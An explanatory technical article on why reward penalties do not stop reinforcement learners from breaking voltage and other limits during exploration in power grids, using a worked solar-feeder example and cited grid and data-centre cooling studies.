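# Why reward penalties do not prevent unsafe exploration when reinforcement learning controls power grids and other physical systems

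## How a reinforcement learner would run part of a power grid

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total future reward. Power engineers have studied it for many years as a way to run electricity networks, where an action might be a command to a battery and the reward might fall with every unit of energy lost. The network's voltages, currents and frequency must stay within set limits, or equipment is damaged and customers lose power. The usual way to keep a learner within these limits is to subtract a penalty from its reward whenever the system crosses one. Learners trained this way still cross limits during training, partly because of how they learn.

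### Why grid engineers want learning at all

Rooftop solar panels feed power into distribution networks, the lower-voltage part of the grid that carries power from substations to homes and businesses. The voltage along a feeder, which is one line of such a network, rises on sunny afternoons when the panels send power back toward the substation, and falls on dark evenings when demand is heavy.

The standard tool for choosing device settings is optimal power flow, a calculation that finds the cheapest settings within the network's limits. *Gym-ANM* (Henry and Ernst, 2021), which presents a set of simulated grid tasks for reinforcement learning, traces the calculation to 1962 and describes it as the dominant approach ever since. It depends on an accurate model of the network, which is hard to obtain for real distribution networks, where the layout changes often, measurements are sparse and solar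 output is uncertain (Akter and Nazaripouya, 2026, *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*).

Another complaint about optimal power flow is its solving time, which grows with the number of devices. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*, judged it too slow to follow rapid changes in load. Their largest test network has 322 buses (the nodes where lines and equipment meet) and 38 separately controlled solar inverters, the electronics that connect panels to the grid. On the high-voltage transmission network, switching is the hard part. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, a benchmark designed with grid operators, count more than 65,000 configurations for a single substation in their larger test grids. They know of no tractable way to find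 the best one at scale, and human operators still choose from experience.

A learned controller does most of its computing during training. Afterwards, a neural network turns measurements into commands almost instantly. Many of the algorithms also need no model of the system, since they learn from feedback alone. *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (Jin, 2025) surveys uses from frequency regulation to demand management.

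Learned controllers are attractive because they are fast and don't need a model, but these advantages don't make them more accurate than a solver with a good model. Wang and colleagues compared a learned controller with optimal power flow and with droop control, a fixed rule by which each inverter reacts to its local voltage. The learned controller wasted less power than droop control but more than optimal power flow. On a winter day in the 322-bus network, its control actions went in the wrong direction, increasing both power losses and voltage deviation. A solver that converges using a correct model also respects the limits by construction. The safety of a learned controller depends on the algorithm, according to the comparison in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024).

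### The learning loop on a solar feeder

Engineers express voltage in per unit, as a fraction of its nominal value, so 1.05 per unit is 5% above nominal. The usual range on a feeder is 0.95 to 1.05. A controller that has to keep every bus in that range repeats the same short cycle all day. In Wang and colleagues' set-up, each cycle, or time step, lasts three minutes, so there are 480 a day.

At the start of each step, the learner receives the *state*: the power each load draws, the power each solar plant produces, the previous inverter settings, and the voltages. It then chooses an *action*, in this case the amount of reactive power each inverter supplies or absorbs. Reactive power is the part of alternating-current power that swings back and forth without doing net work. It shifts the voltage, and inverters can adjust it without giving up much solar energy. Another possible action is curtailment,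 which means feeding in less solar power than the panels could deliver. The power-flow equations then determine the new voltages, while the weather and the customers change the rest of the state independently of the learner.

The learner receives a *reward* after each step. Wang and colleagues calculate it by adding a penalty for voltages away from nominal, averaged over the buses, to 0.1 times the reactive power used, then making the sum negative. The *policy* is the rule that maps the state to the action. It is usually a neural network whose weights change during learning. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to a stopping point. In these experiments, a training episode covers 240 steps, or half a day.

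A reward describes only the step just past, and some actions pay off late. A battery that charges at noon earns nothing until evening. Most algorithms therefore train a second network to produce a *value estimate*, written Q(s, a): the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ per step. With γ = 0.99, the figure in these experiments, a reward 100 steps (five hours) ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one. After each step the algorithm compares its old estimate with a better-informed one,

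r + γ · Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward that has just arrived, s′ is the new state and a′ is the policy's next action. It moves the old estimate part of the way toward this figure. Then it changes the policy so that actions with higher estimates become more likely.

The accuracy of the estimates depends on which actions the learner has tried. If it always repeated the action it currently rates highest, it could not discover whether another would earn more reward, so the algorithm makes it deviate. This is called *exploration*. The simplest method adds a random number to the policy's output. If the policy proposes an inverter setting of 0.20, for example, the inverter might receive 0.31 at one step and 0.14 at the next. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that Henry and Ernst tested on their simulated grid, builds the randomness into the policy itself and trains it to earn high reward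 while keeping its actions varied. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that learning without a model relies heavily on such random decisions.

### The limits a grid has to keep

The 5% voltage margin applies to feeders. For the transmission network in continental Europe, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) sets a normal range of 0.90 to 1.05 per unit on lines between 300 and 400 kilovolts, and 0.90 to 1.118 per unit on lines between 110 and 300 kilovolts.

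*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines line loading as the power flowing through a line divided by the most it can carry without overheating. A line with a loading above 1 is heating beyond its rating. Metal takes time to heat, so operators may specify overloads that a line can bear briefly. They also plan for breakdowns under the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after losing any single component. To meet this rule, they have to run lines well below a loading of 1 in ordinary hours.

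Frequency is shared by the whole interconnected system and drifts when generation and demand differ. In continental Europe the nominal frequency is 50 hertz, and the standard range is 0.05 hertz either side. The regulation that sets this range allows frequency to be outside it for 15,000 minutes a year, a little over ten days, but sets the largest momentary deviation at 0.8 hertz. Equipment has its own tolerances. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/1388* (2016), which governs the connection of large consumers, allows unlimited time between 49.0 and 51.0 hertz and 30 minutes between 51.0 and 51.5 hertz.

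The large spinning generators in power stations all have to turn in step. A generator's rotor angle measures how far its rotor runs ahead of or behind a common rotating reference. *A Review of Neural Network Based Machine Learning Approaches* (2017) defines rotor angle stability as the ability of the machines to stay in step after a fault such as a short circuit. *Fast-Converged Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Dispatch of Large-Scale Power Systems* (2023) gives one numerical criterion, which is that the largest angle between generators at the end of a simulation may not exceed 180 degrees for any fault on a list.

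Some of these limits are stricter than others. A hard constraint must hold at every time step, while a soft constraint may be broken occasionally or for a penalty. Su and colleagues list as hard constraints the balance of power at each bus, equipment ratings, storage capacities, certain voltages and some of the stability conditions. They treat voltage at other buses and the satisfaction of people charging electric cars as soft, because the aim there is to get as close as possible to a standard value. How long a deviation lasts can also matter. A frequency of 50.06 hertz is allowed if it is brief, but a deviation of a full hertz is an immediate emergency. Wang and colleagues chose feeder voltage for their experiments partly because it has a relatively large tolerance and failures there do less harm.

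### Stating the problem with and without limits

The formal name for the loop is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, a reward function, a distribution of starting states, and the discount factor γ. The learner looks for the policy π with the highest expected discounted reward:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ].

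"Markov" means that the current state and action contain everything relevant to the next state. A household's current demand is not enough to predict whether its demand is about to rise or fall, so Henry and Ernst include the time of day in the state.

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps the reward for the operating goal and adds a separate cost c, which measures how badly a step breaks a limit, together with a threshold. Akter and Nazaripouya state voltage control in this form: the reward covers power losses and wear on equipment, and the cost covers voltage. What the threshold applies to makes a large difference. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven versions, of which these matter most for grids:

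- At every step: the cost cₜ stays at or below the threshold at each step t, with probability 1.
- On average: E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d, where d is a budget for the whole run.
- With a given probability: the chance that the system leaves the safe region at any point in the run is at most δ.

Suppose one policy breaks a voltage limit for a single step every day, and another breaks it for 100 steps in a row, but only on one day in a hundred. Both average one violation a day, so both meet an undiscounted budget of one violation a day on average. Only the second meets a rule that at most 5% of days may contain a violation, and neither meets a rule that the voltage must stay within the limit at every step.

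The chance of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number of violations, a fact Wachi and colleagues use in their proofs. Keeping the expected number below 0.05 a day therefore keeps the daily chance below 5%. But a low chance doesn't guarantee a low expected number, since the second policy has a 1% chance of any violation and still averages one. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that, with a suitable cost, a constraint in the average form can imply one in the probability form, although the two are not equivalent.

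According to Marchesini and colleagues, the every-step form describes grid limits better, but the average form is often easier to train with. It is easier because an expected sum of costs has the same structure as an expected sum of rewards, so the same algorithms can estimate and improve both. Later methods make use of the separation between cost and reward. Some adjust the weight on the cost during training, and others correct actions before they reach the grid.

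### The penalised reward and a running example

The conventional approach does without the separate constraint. It folds the limit into the reward:

penalised reward = objective − λ × violation.

The violation measures how far the system is beyond its limit, and is zero within it. The designer picks the penalty weight λ before training, and it converts excess voltage into the units of the objective, such as energy or money. Any standard algorithm can then maximise the penalised objective without modification. Akter and Nazaripouya report that most existing methods for voltage control use fixed penalty weights.

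In Henry and Ernst's design, for example, the objective is the negative of the energy lost, including solar and wind power the controller curtails, and the violation term covers bus voltages and line ratings. In their introductory six-bus network, λ is 1,000. They also clip each ordinary reward to between −100 and 100, and apply a one-time penalty of 20,000 if the grid collapses. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) combines voltage deviation, device operation and power losses in one number for each hour of control.

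The mechanics are easiest to follow on a feeder small enough to work out by hand. Take one solar plant at the far end of a line, with no customers nearby and full sun at every step. The controller chooses p, the share of the solar output that it feeds in, between 0 and 1. The substation holds its own end of the line at 1.00 per unit. For small differences in voltage, the rise along the line is roughly the line's resistance times the power sent back through it. If full output raises the voltage by 0.10, the voltage at the end of the line is

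v = 1.00 + 0.10p.

The upper voltage limit of 1.05 per unit is a hard constraint here, so p, the fraction of output fed in, must not exceed 0.5. The reward at each three-minute step is p. Feeding in half the output all day earns a total of 240 over the 480 steps. Feeding in all of it earns 480 but holds the voltage at the end of the line at 1.10 per unit.

With a penalty for the excess voltage, the reward becomes

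p − λ × max(0, v − 1.05).

At p = 0.7, for example, the voltage is 1.07, the violation is 0.02, and the penalised reward is 0.7 − 0.02λ. The plant has no battery and nothing carries over from one step to the next, so discounting does not affect the best choice of p, which depends only on λ and the limit.

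## Why the learner crosses limits before it learns to respect them

An engineer who knows the formula for the small feeder can calculate that feeding in 70% of the solar output incurs a penalty of 0.02λ. A learner without a model has only the rewards from the actions it has tried, so it finds out where the penalty starts by trying an action that incurs it.

A learner that starts with no knowledge of the system and trains directly on it is likely to cross limits before it learns to respect them. The penalty is zero everywhere inside a limit, so the rewards give no sign of the limit until the system crosses it. Exploration varies actions at random, which can push the system past the limit. A single violation usually corrects the value estimates only partly, so the policy changes only after repeated violations. Violations continue even then, because the learner keeps exploring. Most grid learners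 train in a simulator instead, where a violation damages no equipment.

### No warning inside the limit

Suppose the learner has so far tried settings of p between 0.1 and 0.4. The voltage stayed between 1.01 and 1.04 per unit, and every reward was equal to p. The rewards would have been the same with the limit at 1.10 or with no limit. A heavier penalty would not have changed them either, because λ multiplies a violation of zero.

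These rewards do increase as the learner feeds in more. Most of the learners in this section are *actor-critic* algorithms, in which the policy network is called the actor and the value network the critic. The algorithm updates the actor by calculating how the critic's estimate changes with the action, then shifting the policy in the direction that raises the estimate. So far the estimate rises with p. The critic's training data contains no sign of the limit at 0.5, so its estimates are likely to keep rising past that point, and each update moves the policy closer to the limit. A purely value-based learner has no actor and picks the action with the highest estimate. If its estimates follow the same trend, it picks full output, which brings the voltage at the end of the line to 1.10 per unit.

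In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) point out that a learner that starts with a random policy and no prior knowledge of its environment cannot guarantee that it will respect limits early in training, however carefully the penalties are designed.

### How often the noise crosses the limit

Yu and colleagues describe most exploration techniques as "blind to the risk of actions". Suppose the policy's average setting for p on the small feeder is 0.45, and the algorithm adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without the noise, the voltage would stay at 1.045 per unit, which is within the limit. With the noise, p exceeds 0.5 and the voltage exceeds the limit whenever the noise is above 0.05, or half a standard deviation. This happens on about 31% of steps, or 148 of the 480 steps in a day, and the voltage on those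 steps averages about 1.056 per unit.

A lower average setting reduces the number of violations, but it also wastes solar energy:

| Average setting of p | Share of steps above 1.05 per unit | Steps above 1.05 per day | Total fed in per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 240 | 240 |
| 0.45 | 31% | 148 | 216 |
| 0.40 | 16% | 76 | 192 |
| 0.30 | 2.3% | 11 | 144 |
| 0.20 | 0.13% | 0.6 | 96 |

Lowering the average setting from 0.45 to 0.20 loses more than half of the energy, and the feeder still exceeds its limit about twice every three days. Normally distributed noise has no upper bound, so no average setting brings the probability of a violation to zero.

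Forbidding any p above 0.5 works on this feeder because the voltage depends on p alone. On a feeder with customers and several inverters, the highest safe setting changes with the load, the sunshine and what the other inverters are doing. In *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance*, Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour (2026) train a learner to control power-electronic devices that link parts of a distribution network. They trim each noisy command to the device's capacity, which they know in advance, but they cannot trim it to the voltage limits in the same way because the voltages depend on how the whole network responds to all the devices together.

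### From one violation to a changed policy

After a violation, the penalty changes the value estimates gradually. Suppose λ is 100 and the critic, extending the trend from lower settings, estimates that p = 0.7 is worth 0.7. (Future rewards are the same for every setting on this feeder, so the example leaves them out.) The noise then produces p = 0.7 for the first time, and the reward is 0.7 − 2 = −1.3. If the algorithm moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward this reward, the estimate falls to 0.5. The best permitted setting also earns 0.5, so the learner still has no reason to prefer it. A second violation lowers the estimate to 0.32. If the algorithm moves only a hundredth of the way each time, which makes learning steadier, it takes 11 violations before the estimate for p = 0.7 drops below 0.5. A heavier penalty makes each correction larger, but the learner must still violate the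 limit before the first correction can happen.

The delay is longer when the mistake comes well before the violation. For example, a battery on the feeder should absorb the midday surplus, but the learner charges it too early, so it is full at noon and the voltage exceeds the limit. The penalty arrives at noon, 20 steps after the harmful action at 11:00. The update r + γ · Q(s′, a′) corrects the estimate for one step using the estimate for the next. The simplest algorithm updates each step once, in order, so the first bad day changes only the estimate for noon. The second also changes the estimate for 11:57. If the same events repeat every day, the estimate for the action at 11:00 first changes on day 21. Dalal and colleagues describe this delay when they write that a learner must "violate the constraints enough times for the negative effect to propagate".

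Practical algorithms need fewer repetitions. Many keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps that they sample at random for further updates, so one violation can contribute many times. Neural networks also carry a correction over to similar states and actions. But many algorithms slow the spread of corrections to keep learning stable, by calculating the target figure with a second, slowly changing copy of the networks. In Mylonas, Varvarigos and Tsaousoglou (2025), *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources*, this copy moves 5% of the way toward the current networks at each update, so it takes about 14 updates to pass on half of a change. Random sampling can also slow learning from a recent violation, which becomes a smaller part of the buffer as it fills. Hussain and colleagues therefore add the latest steps to every sample.

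Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another common algorithm, learns from fresh experience rather than a long-term buffer, so it needs new violations to keep learning about the limit. Akter and Nazaripouya found that PPO improved more slowly than soft actor-critic on their test feeder, which they attribute to soft actor-critic's reuse of old data.

### Violations after the policy has improved

If the critic's estimates become perfect and λ is large enough that crossing the limit no longer increases the total reward, the best setting is p = 0.5, exactly at the limit. Some algorithms train a deterministic policy and add the noise separately. Their policy settles at 0.5, and the noise pushes p over the limit on half of all steps, or 240 times a day. This is more often than before, when the less accurate policy averaged 0.45. Shrinking the noise makes the violations smaller but no less frequent,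 because the noise still raises p half the time.

Other algorithms, such as soft actor-critic, treat the noise as part of the policy, so they account for its effects. They stay further from the limit, by a distance that depends on the penalty. Raising the average setting by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the reward per step. It also raises the voltage by 0.001 per unit, which adds 0.001λ to the penalty on each step that is already over the limit. With λ = 100, the added penalty is 0.1, ten times the added reward, so the two balance when one step in ten is over the limit. If the noise stays at 0.1, the policy with the highest penalised reward therefore causes 48 violations a day.

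Turning off the noise after training would end these violations in the example, but the learner would also stop searching for better actions. That search matters on a real feeder because new solar panels and new customers change the best settings from year to year.

### The 2018 experiment

Dalal and colleagues compared penalties with a different safeguard on four simulated tasks. In two, the learner sets a ball's velocity to move it toward a changing target, either along a line or inside a cube. In the other two, it fires thrusters to steer a spaceship to a fixed target, either in a corridor or in a diamond-shaped arena. An episode ends immediately if the ball leaves its region or the spaceship touches a wall.

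Dalal and colleagues used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method that adds exploration noise separately. In the first arm of the experiment, they penalized the learner whenever it came within a set margin of the boundary. They tried six margins from 0.08 to 0.23, where the ball's range and the corridor are each 1 wide. The penalty was on the same scale as the reward. It was 1 in the ball tasks and 1,000 in the spaceship tasks, where the reward for reaching the target is also 1,000. They trained ten learners for each margin in each task, each from a different random seed. After every training episode, they ran an evaluation episode and recorded whether it ended in a violation.

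With every margin, a significant share of the evaluation episodes ended in violations. A wider margin did not reliably reduce them, and the best margin varied between tasks without any pattern. The penalty helped the learner earn more reward in the ball tasks, but in the spaceship tasks it lowered the reward, and the learner never found a reasonable policy.

The second arm replaced the penalty with a safety layer, which makes the smallest change to a proposed action that keeps its predicted result within the limits. No evaluation episode ended in a violation for any of the ten seeds in any of the four tasks. The learner also reached high rewards much faster because violations no longer cut its episodes short.

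The count of zero violations excludes the data used to train the safety layer. The layer relies on predictions from a model that Dalal and colleagues trained beforehand on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task. Those episodes ended when time ran out or the system hit a limit, so the learner avoided violations by relying on earlier exploration that could reach the limits. Dalal and colleagues compare this arrangement to industrial plants where a conservative backup controller takes over when an alarm goes off. Without such a backup, some of the violations would happen earlier, before the count begins.

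The comparison also put penalties at some disadvantage, because Dalal and colleagues varied the margin but not the size of the penalty, and ending the episode at every violation made the spaceship's only reward harder to find. A large enough penalty can produce a policy that is safe once training is finished. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained a simulated vehicle to follow a winding path that sometimes led outside its permitted lane. The vehicle stayed within its limits in all 10,000 test episodes when trained with a heavy penalty, but in only 1.8% of them when trained with a light one. These tests took place after training, so they do not show how often the heavily penalised vehicle left the lane while it was learning.

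### Violations during training on simulated feeders

Three recent studies tracked voltage violations on simulated feeders during training. In one, Mylonas and colleagues used learners to control batteries and reductions in demand at five buildings on a 33-bus feeder. Two of the learners had a penalty for voltage violations in the reward. Their violation costs started high and fell only after about 500 of the 1,000 training episodes. One of these learners, a version of PPO for several controllers, kept producing small spikes until the end. A third learner used a safety layer instead of the voltage penalty, and its violation cost was zero throughout. The penalty was very light, at one euro per unit of excess, so a voltage 0.01 per unit too high cost a cent or two. A heavier penalty might have reduced the violations sooner.

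Akter and Nazaripouya trained learners to control a 13-node feeder hour by hour. PPO began with the highest share of voltages outside the limits and was still violating them at the end of training. Soft actor-critic improved faster, but violations kept recurring. Adding a penalty weight that adjusted automatically during training reduced soft actor-critic's violations further, though a few still occurred late in training.

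Hussain and colleagues used a larger feeder, with 123 buses, and stricter limits of 0.97 to 1.03 per unit. As in the example above, the time step was three minutes and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. They compared DDPG and a refinement of it with two methods that adjust a penalty weight during training. All four caused frequent, large violations early on, and DDPG did badly throughout. One of the methods that adjust the weight improved sharply within the first 2,000 updates, while the other did about as well as the refined DDPG, which made no such adjustment.

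One method uses a second network to predict whether each proposed action will cause a violation and, if so, replace it. Over all of training, the method's violation score was more than 96% below that of DDPG and more than 91% below that of the best competing method. Some violations still occurred because the second network also had to learn from them.

The three studies measure violations differently, so their figures cannot be compared with each other or with the 148 steps a day in the example. Mylonas and colleagues report a normalised cost, Akter and Nazaripouya the percentage of voltage readings outside the limits, and Hussain and colleagues the total size of the violations multiplied by their average number. In all three studies, most violations occur at the start of training, and several of the learners still commit some near the end.

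### Ways to avoid the early violations

One proposal is to start from a cautious policy instead of a random one. On the small feeder, a learner that starts with an average setting of 0.2 rarely crosses the limit, because the noise is seldom large enough. But its rewards still contain no sign of the limit and still rise with p, so each update moves the policy up the table above, toward settings where violations are common. A cautious start therefore only postpones the violations unless something else keeps the policy from drifting. It also requires a policy that is safe in all conditions, which may be hard to find. For example, absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage on a sunny afternoon, but can pull it below 0.95 per unit on a dark evening.

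Expert demonstrations can give the learner information about a limit before the learner crosses it. Hussain and colleagues trained their policies partly on the solutions of an optimal power flow solver, which respect the voltage limits. The solver took 11 to 25 minutes to compute each day's schedule and often failed to find a solution. They also found that the imitated actions became less safe once the algorithm added exploration noise, so a learner trained on demonstrations can still cross the limit.

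Good examples alone also leave the position of the limit unclear. A learner that has seen only settings below 0.4 cannot tell whether 0.45 is dangerous or merely unusual. In *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) therefore trained a network to recognise unsafe actions using examples of actions after which the system could still recover and actions after which failure was certain, such as continuing to accelerate a vehicle when it is already too late to brake. Such examples are often unavailable, so their algorithm generates its own by running many copies of the task and letting some fail, which is acceptable in a simulator.

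An algorithm that learns entirely from logged data takes no actions of its own, so it cannot cause violations on the grid while it trains. Yu and colleagues point out that this approach suffers from distribution shift. The records reflect the operators' decisions, and the value estimates become unreliable for states and actions the operators avoided. A log from a well-run feeder will contain few violations to learn from. Any further learning on the live system brings back exploration noise. A human supervisor could veto dangerous actions at that stage, but Yu and colleagues consider constant supervision impractical because training can take millions of steps.

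A warning penalty, which starts before the limit, deals most directly with the lack of information, because the learner can discover the danger while the voltage is still acceptable. If the penalty on the small feeder starts at 1.03 per unit and is heavy enough, a policy with separately added noise settles at p = 0.3. The noise still pushes the voltage over the real limit on about 11 steps a day, and the feeder delivers 40% less energy than it safely could. The designer has to know how far noise, clouds and changes in demand can move the voltage in one step, because a single step can cross the whole warning zone if it is too narrow.

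Dalal and colleagues used warning penalties of this kind, and violations occurred with all six margins they tested. Hussain and colleagues' reward had an even wider warning zone, since it fell with any deviation from nominal voltage, but their learners still broke the limits often at the start. As with penalties for actual violations, a learner has to experience the warnings several times before its policy changes, and in the meantime exploration noise can push it past the limits.

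Akter and Nazaripouya avoid most violations by running a power-flow simulation of each proposed action before carrying it out. If this check shows a violation, their system looks for a corrected action to send to the feeder. It also stores the rejected action with a reduced reward, so the learner receives a penalty for a violation that happened only in the check. With this addition, the share of voltages outside the limits quickly fell to nearly zero during training. However, the test feeder was itself a simulation that ran on the same power-flow software as the check, so the predictions were far more accurate than they would be with an imperfect model of a real feeder.

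## What training in a simulator solves and what it leaves

Every violation in the three feeder studies happened in software, as is normal for grid research. Su and colleagues found that learners rarely train on real systems, and that the exceptions are mainly low-risk settings such as buildings. This supports a strong objection to worrying about unsafe exploration, which is that violations don't matter if they happen only in a simulator. A simulated feeder can exceed 1.05 per unit repeatedly without damaging anything. The engineer can then switch off the exploration noise, test the finished policy and install it only if it passes.

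The objection is right about early violations, which don't have to happen on a real grid if there is a good simulator. Even some methods designed for safety need a period in simulation first, because they cannot enforce limits early in training. To answer the objection, a critic of reward penalties has to show that the simulator differs from the grid in ways that matter, that the policy must keep learning after installation, or that violations harm learning even in simulation.

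### Differences between the simulator and the grid

Engineers know the power-flow equations well, but a simulator also needs numbers for every line, load and device. Su and colleagues list several problems: inaccurate parameters (especially in distribution networks), sensor and communication delays, and equipment that does not carry out commands exactly. *A Critical Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Techniques in Smart Grid Applications* (Bui, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes accurate modelling of large modern networks as sometimes "nearly impossible".

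A penalised policy is sensitive to such errors because its best setting lies exactly at the limit. On the small feeder, full output raises the simulated voltage by 0.10, so the learner settles at p = 0.5. If the real line has a fifth more resistance, full output raises the voltage by 0.12, and the same setting brings it to 1.06 per unit. The feeder then exceeds its limit at every step of the sunny day, even without exploration noise. A heavier penalty would not have prevented this, because p = 0.5 caused no violation in the simulator.

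Switching has a similar effect. If operators reroute the feeder along a longer path after a fault, and full output then raises the voltage by 0.15, the old setting produces 1.075 per unit. New customers and electric cars also create combinations of load and sunshine missing from the training data.

One remedy is to train with a margin below the real limit. A learner trained with a limit of 1.04 settles at p = 0.4, which keeps the voltage within 1.05 unless the resistance is more than 25% higher than the model assumes. The margin reduces the energy delivered by a fifth. Another remedy is to vary the simulator during training. Suppose the voltage rise at full output is equally likely to take any value between 0.08 and 0.12, and the learner cannot tell which value applies. With λ = 100, the setting with the highest average penalised reward is about 0.43, and it breaks the limit on about 8% of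 the simulated lines. A heavier penalty reduces this share toward zero, but only for lines within the range the engineer included. A policy that observes the voltage can do better, because it can infer the resistance from the effect of its last action.

Model error is a good reason to distrust a policy that has run only in a simulator, and it also affects safety layers, which rely on a model's predictions. But the policy in this example had already stopped exploring when the violations occurred. They show that passing a simulated test is not enough to establish that a policy is safe, but they are not by themselves a reason to avoid exploring in a simulator.

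### Changes after installation

Power networks change as components age and operators add or remove lines. Similar changes in cooling plants can quickly affect a controller. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials by DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane at two sites. The chillers, which cool the water that circulates through the buildings, lose capacity over months or years as scale and dirt build up, and cleaning restores their efficiency immediately. Temperature sensors also drift, and their readings jump when someone recalibrates them. The team retrained its model every day.

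However, a controller can sometimes keep learning without exploring on the physical system. If ordinary measurements reveal how the system has changed, an engineer can update the simulator, retrain the policy there and install the new version with its exploration noise switched off. For example, meter readings show a new customer's demand whatever the controller does.

Operating records are less useful when the effect of an action has changed and the controller never varies that action. If an inverter always receives the same command, its records show little about how the voltage would respond to a different one. Someone then has to test the equipment or let the controller explore. The need for live exploration therefore depends on how much engineers can learn from normal operation, and a short, supervised test is often enough to fill the gap.

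### Collapsed simulations and short episodes

Violations can also spoil training inside the simulator. The formula v = 1.00 + 0.10p for the small feeder is an approximation. The voltage rise depends on the current, which is the power divided by the voltage, so a more exact version is

v = 1.00 + 0.10p / v.

Its normal solution is v = ½(1 + √(1 + 0.4p)), which exists whenever the plant feeds power in. Suppose the site also has a large battery and can draw power from the grid, which makes p negative. If the learner tries to draw more than 2.5 times the plant's full output, the number under the square root becomes negative, and no voltage satisfies the equation. A real line could not deliver that much power, and its voltage would collapse. On larger networks, a program solves the equations by repeated approximation, which sometimes fails to converge even when a solution exists.

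Without a voltage, the simulator cannot calculate the size of the violation, so the designer usually ends the episode and subtracts a fixed amount from the reward, such as the 20,000 Henry and Ernst use for a collapsed grid. The penalty is the same for drawing 2.6 times the plant's output as for drawing 10 times, so it doesn't show which action was closer to acceptable. A very large penalty can also dominate the critic's training. If the critic minimises squared error, one error of 20,000 counts as much as 40,000 errors of 100, the largest ordinary reward in Henry and Ernst's design. Small differences between good settings then have little influence on the updates.

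Ending the episode also limits the data available to the learner. Suppose each episode should last 240 three-minute steps, from midnight to noon, but an untrained policy collapses the grid after 10. A thousand episodes then provide 10,000 steps instead of 240,000. All of them come from the first half hour after midnight, so none include sunshine. Episode length matters enough in grid research that *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026), which covers controllers that reconfigure simulated networks, reports the average number of steps survived alongside the reward.

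This is partly why Dalal and colleagues' penalised learners did worse than learners with a safety layer. Unsafe exploration can therefore produce a worse policy even when it damages nothing.

In a simulator, the designer can work around this problem by starting episodes at different times of day, beginning with easier conditions, or letting an episode continue after a violation, such as a voltage of 1.06, if the equations still have a solution. Some simulated failures are also useful, including those that Pham and colleagues generated as training examples. The problem still harms learning, mainly by lengthening training and producing a worse policy, but engineers can deal with much of this before installation.

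### Learning from logged data

If no good simulator exists, a learner can train on records from the real system, which is called *offline reinforcement learning*. But without exploration, the learner loses its usual way of detecting wrong estimates.

Suppose the operators of the small feeder always kept p between 0.3 and 0.4. The logged rewards rise with p, so the critic may extrapolate and estimate a reward of 1 for full output. With λ = 100, the true reward for full output is 1 − 5 = −4. A learner on the live feeder would try full output and get the penalty, but the offline learner never tries it, so nothing corrects the estimate before installation.

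The error can also spread to actions that are in the log. The target r + γ · Q(s′, a′) includes the estimate for the policy's next action, and the policy tends to choose actions with high estimates. With γ = 0.99, an error that recurs at every step can grow to 100 times its original size. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call these estimates "falsely optimistic". To limit the problem, most offline algorithms lower the estimates for rare actions or keep the policy close to the logged ones. On the small feeder, this would keep p at or below about 0.4. The voltage would be safe, but the learner would never find the better setting of 0.5.

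A model trained on logs can also fail to learn what an action does. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic, Lu and colleagues compared three sources of data for learning how fans and water valves affect conditions in a large Google data centre. One model used a week of records from the existing controllers, which kept the cooled air a fixed number of degrees warmer than the incoming water. A model could learn this relationship without learning the effect of the valves. The other two models each used three hours of data, one from random exploration and the other from actions that looked best at the time, with no deliberate exploration.

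Each model then guided the cooling for about a day. The average cost of power and water was 110 units with the exploration data, 118 with the week of logs and 140 with the unexplored "best" actions. Because conditions differed across the three days, Lazic and colleagues also split the results by water temperature and server load. The exploration data gave the lowest cost in all four groups, although the logs covered 56 times as many hours.

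Luo and colleagues had the same problem in their two buildings. They had less than a year of records, and the existing controller had followed fixed rules, so many settings never changed. Their neural network predicted the logged results well without using the actions. They found this by changing one action at a time, such as reducing two running chillers to one, and checking whether the predicted energy use changed as engineers expected. Choosing the inputs more carefully helped, but the model still missed some effects, including that of the number of water pumps. The team eventually trained only on data from its own controller, even though the old logs were about ten times larger.

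Offline learning can still work when the model includes enough knowledge of the physical system. Zhan and colleagues specified in their model which sensors and cooling units affect each other, and required its predictions to be consistent forward and backward in time. They also penalised policies that moved too far from the logged data. The resulting controller ran in a commercial data centre without violating a limit.

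### Trials on real equipment

In 2016, a Google program began recommending data centre cooling settings to human operators. By 2018, it was controlling cooling directly in several data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the program chooses new settings every five minutes and rejects any action whose effect it cannot predict with confidence. They do not mention deliberate exploration. The program checks its choice against the operators' limits, and the local control system then checks it again. A violation triggers an automatic switch to a neutral state. Operators can also end AI control at any time, and conventional rules then run the cooling.

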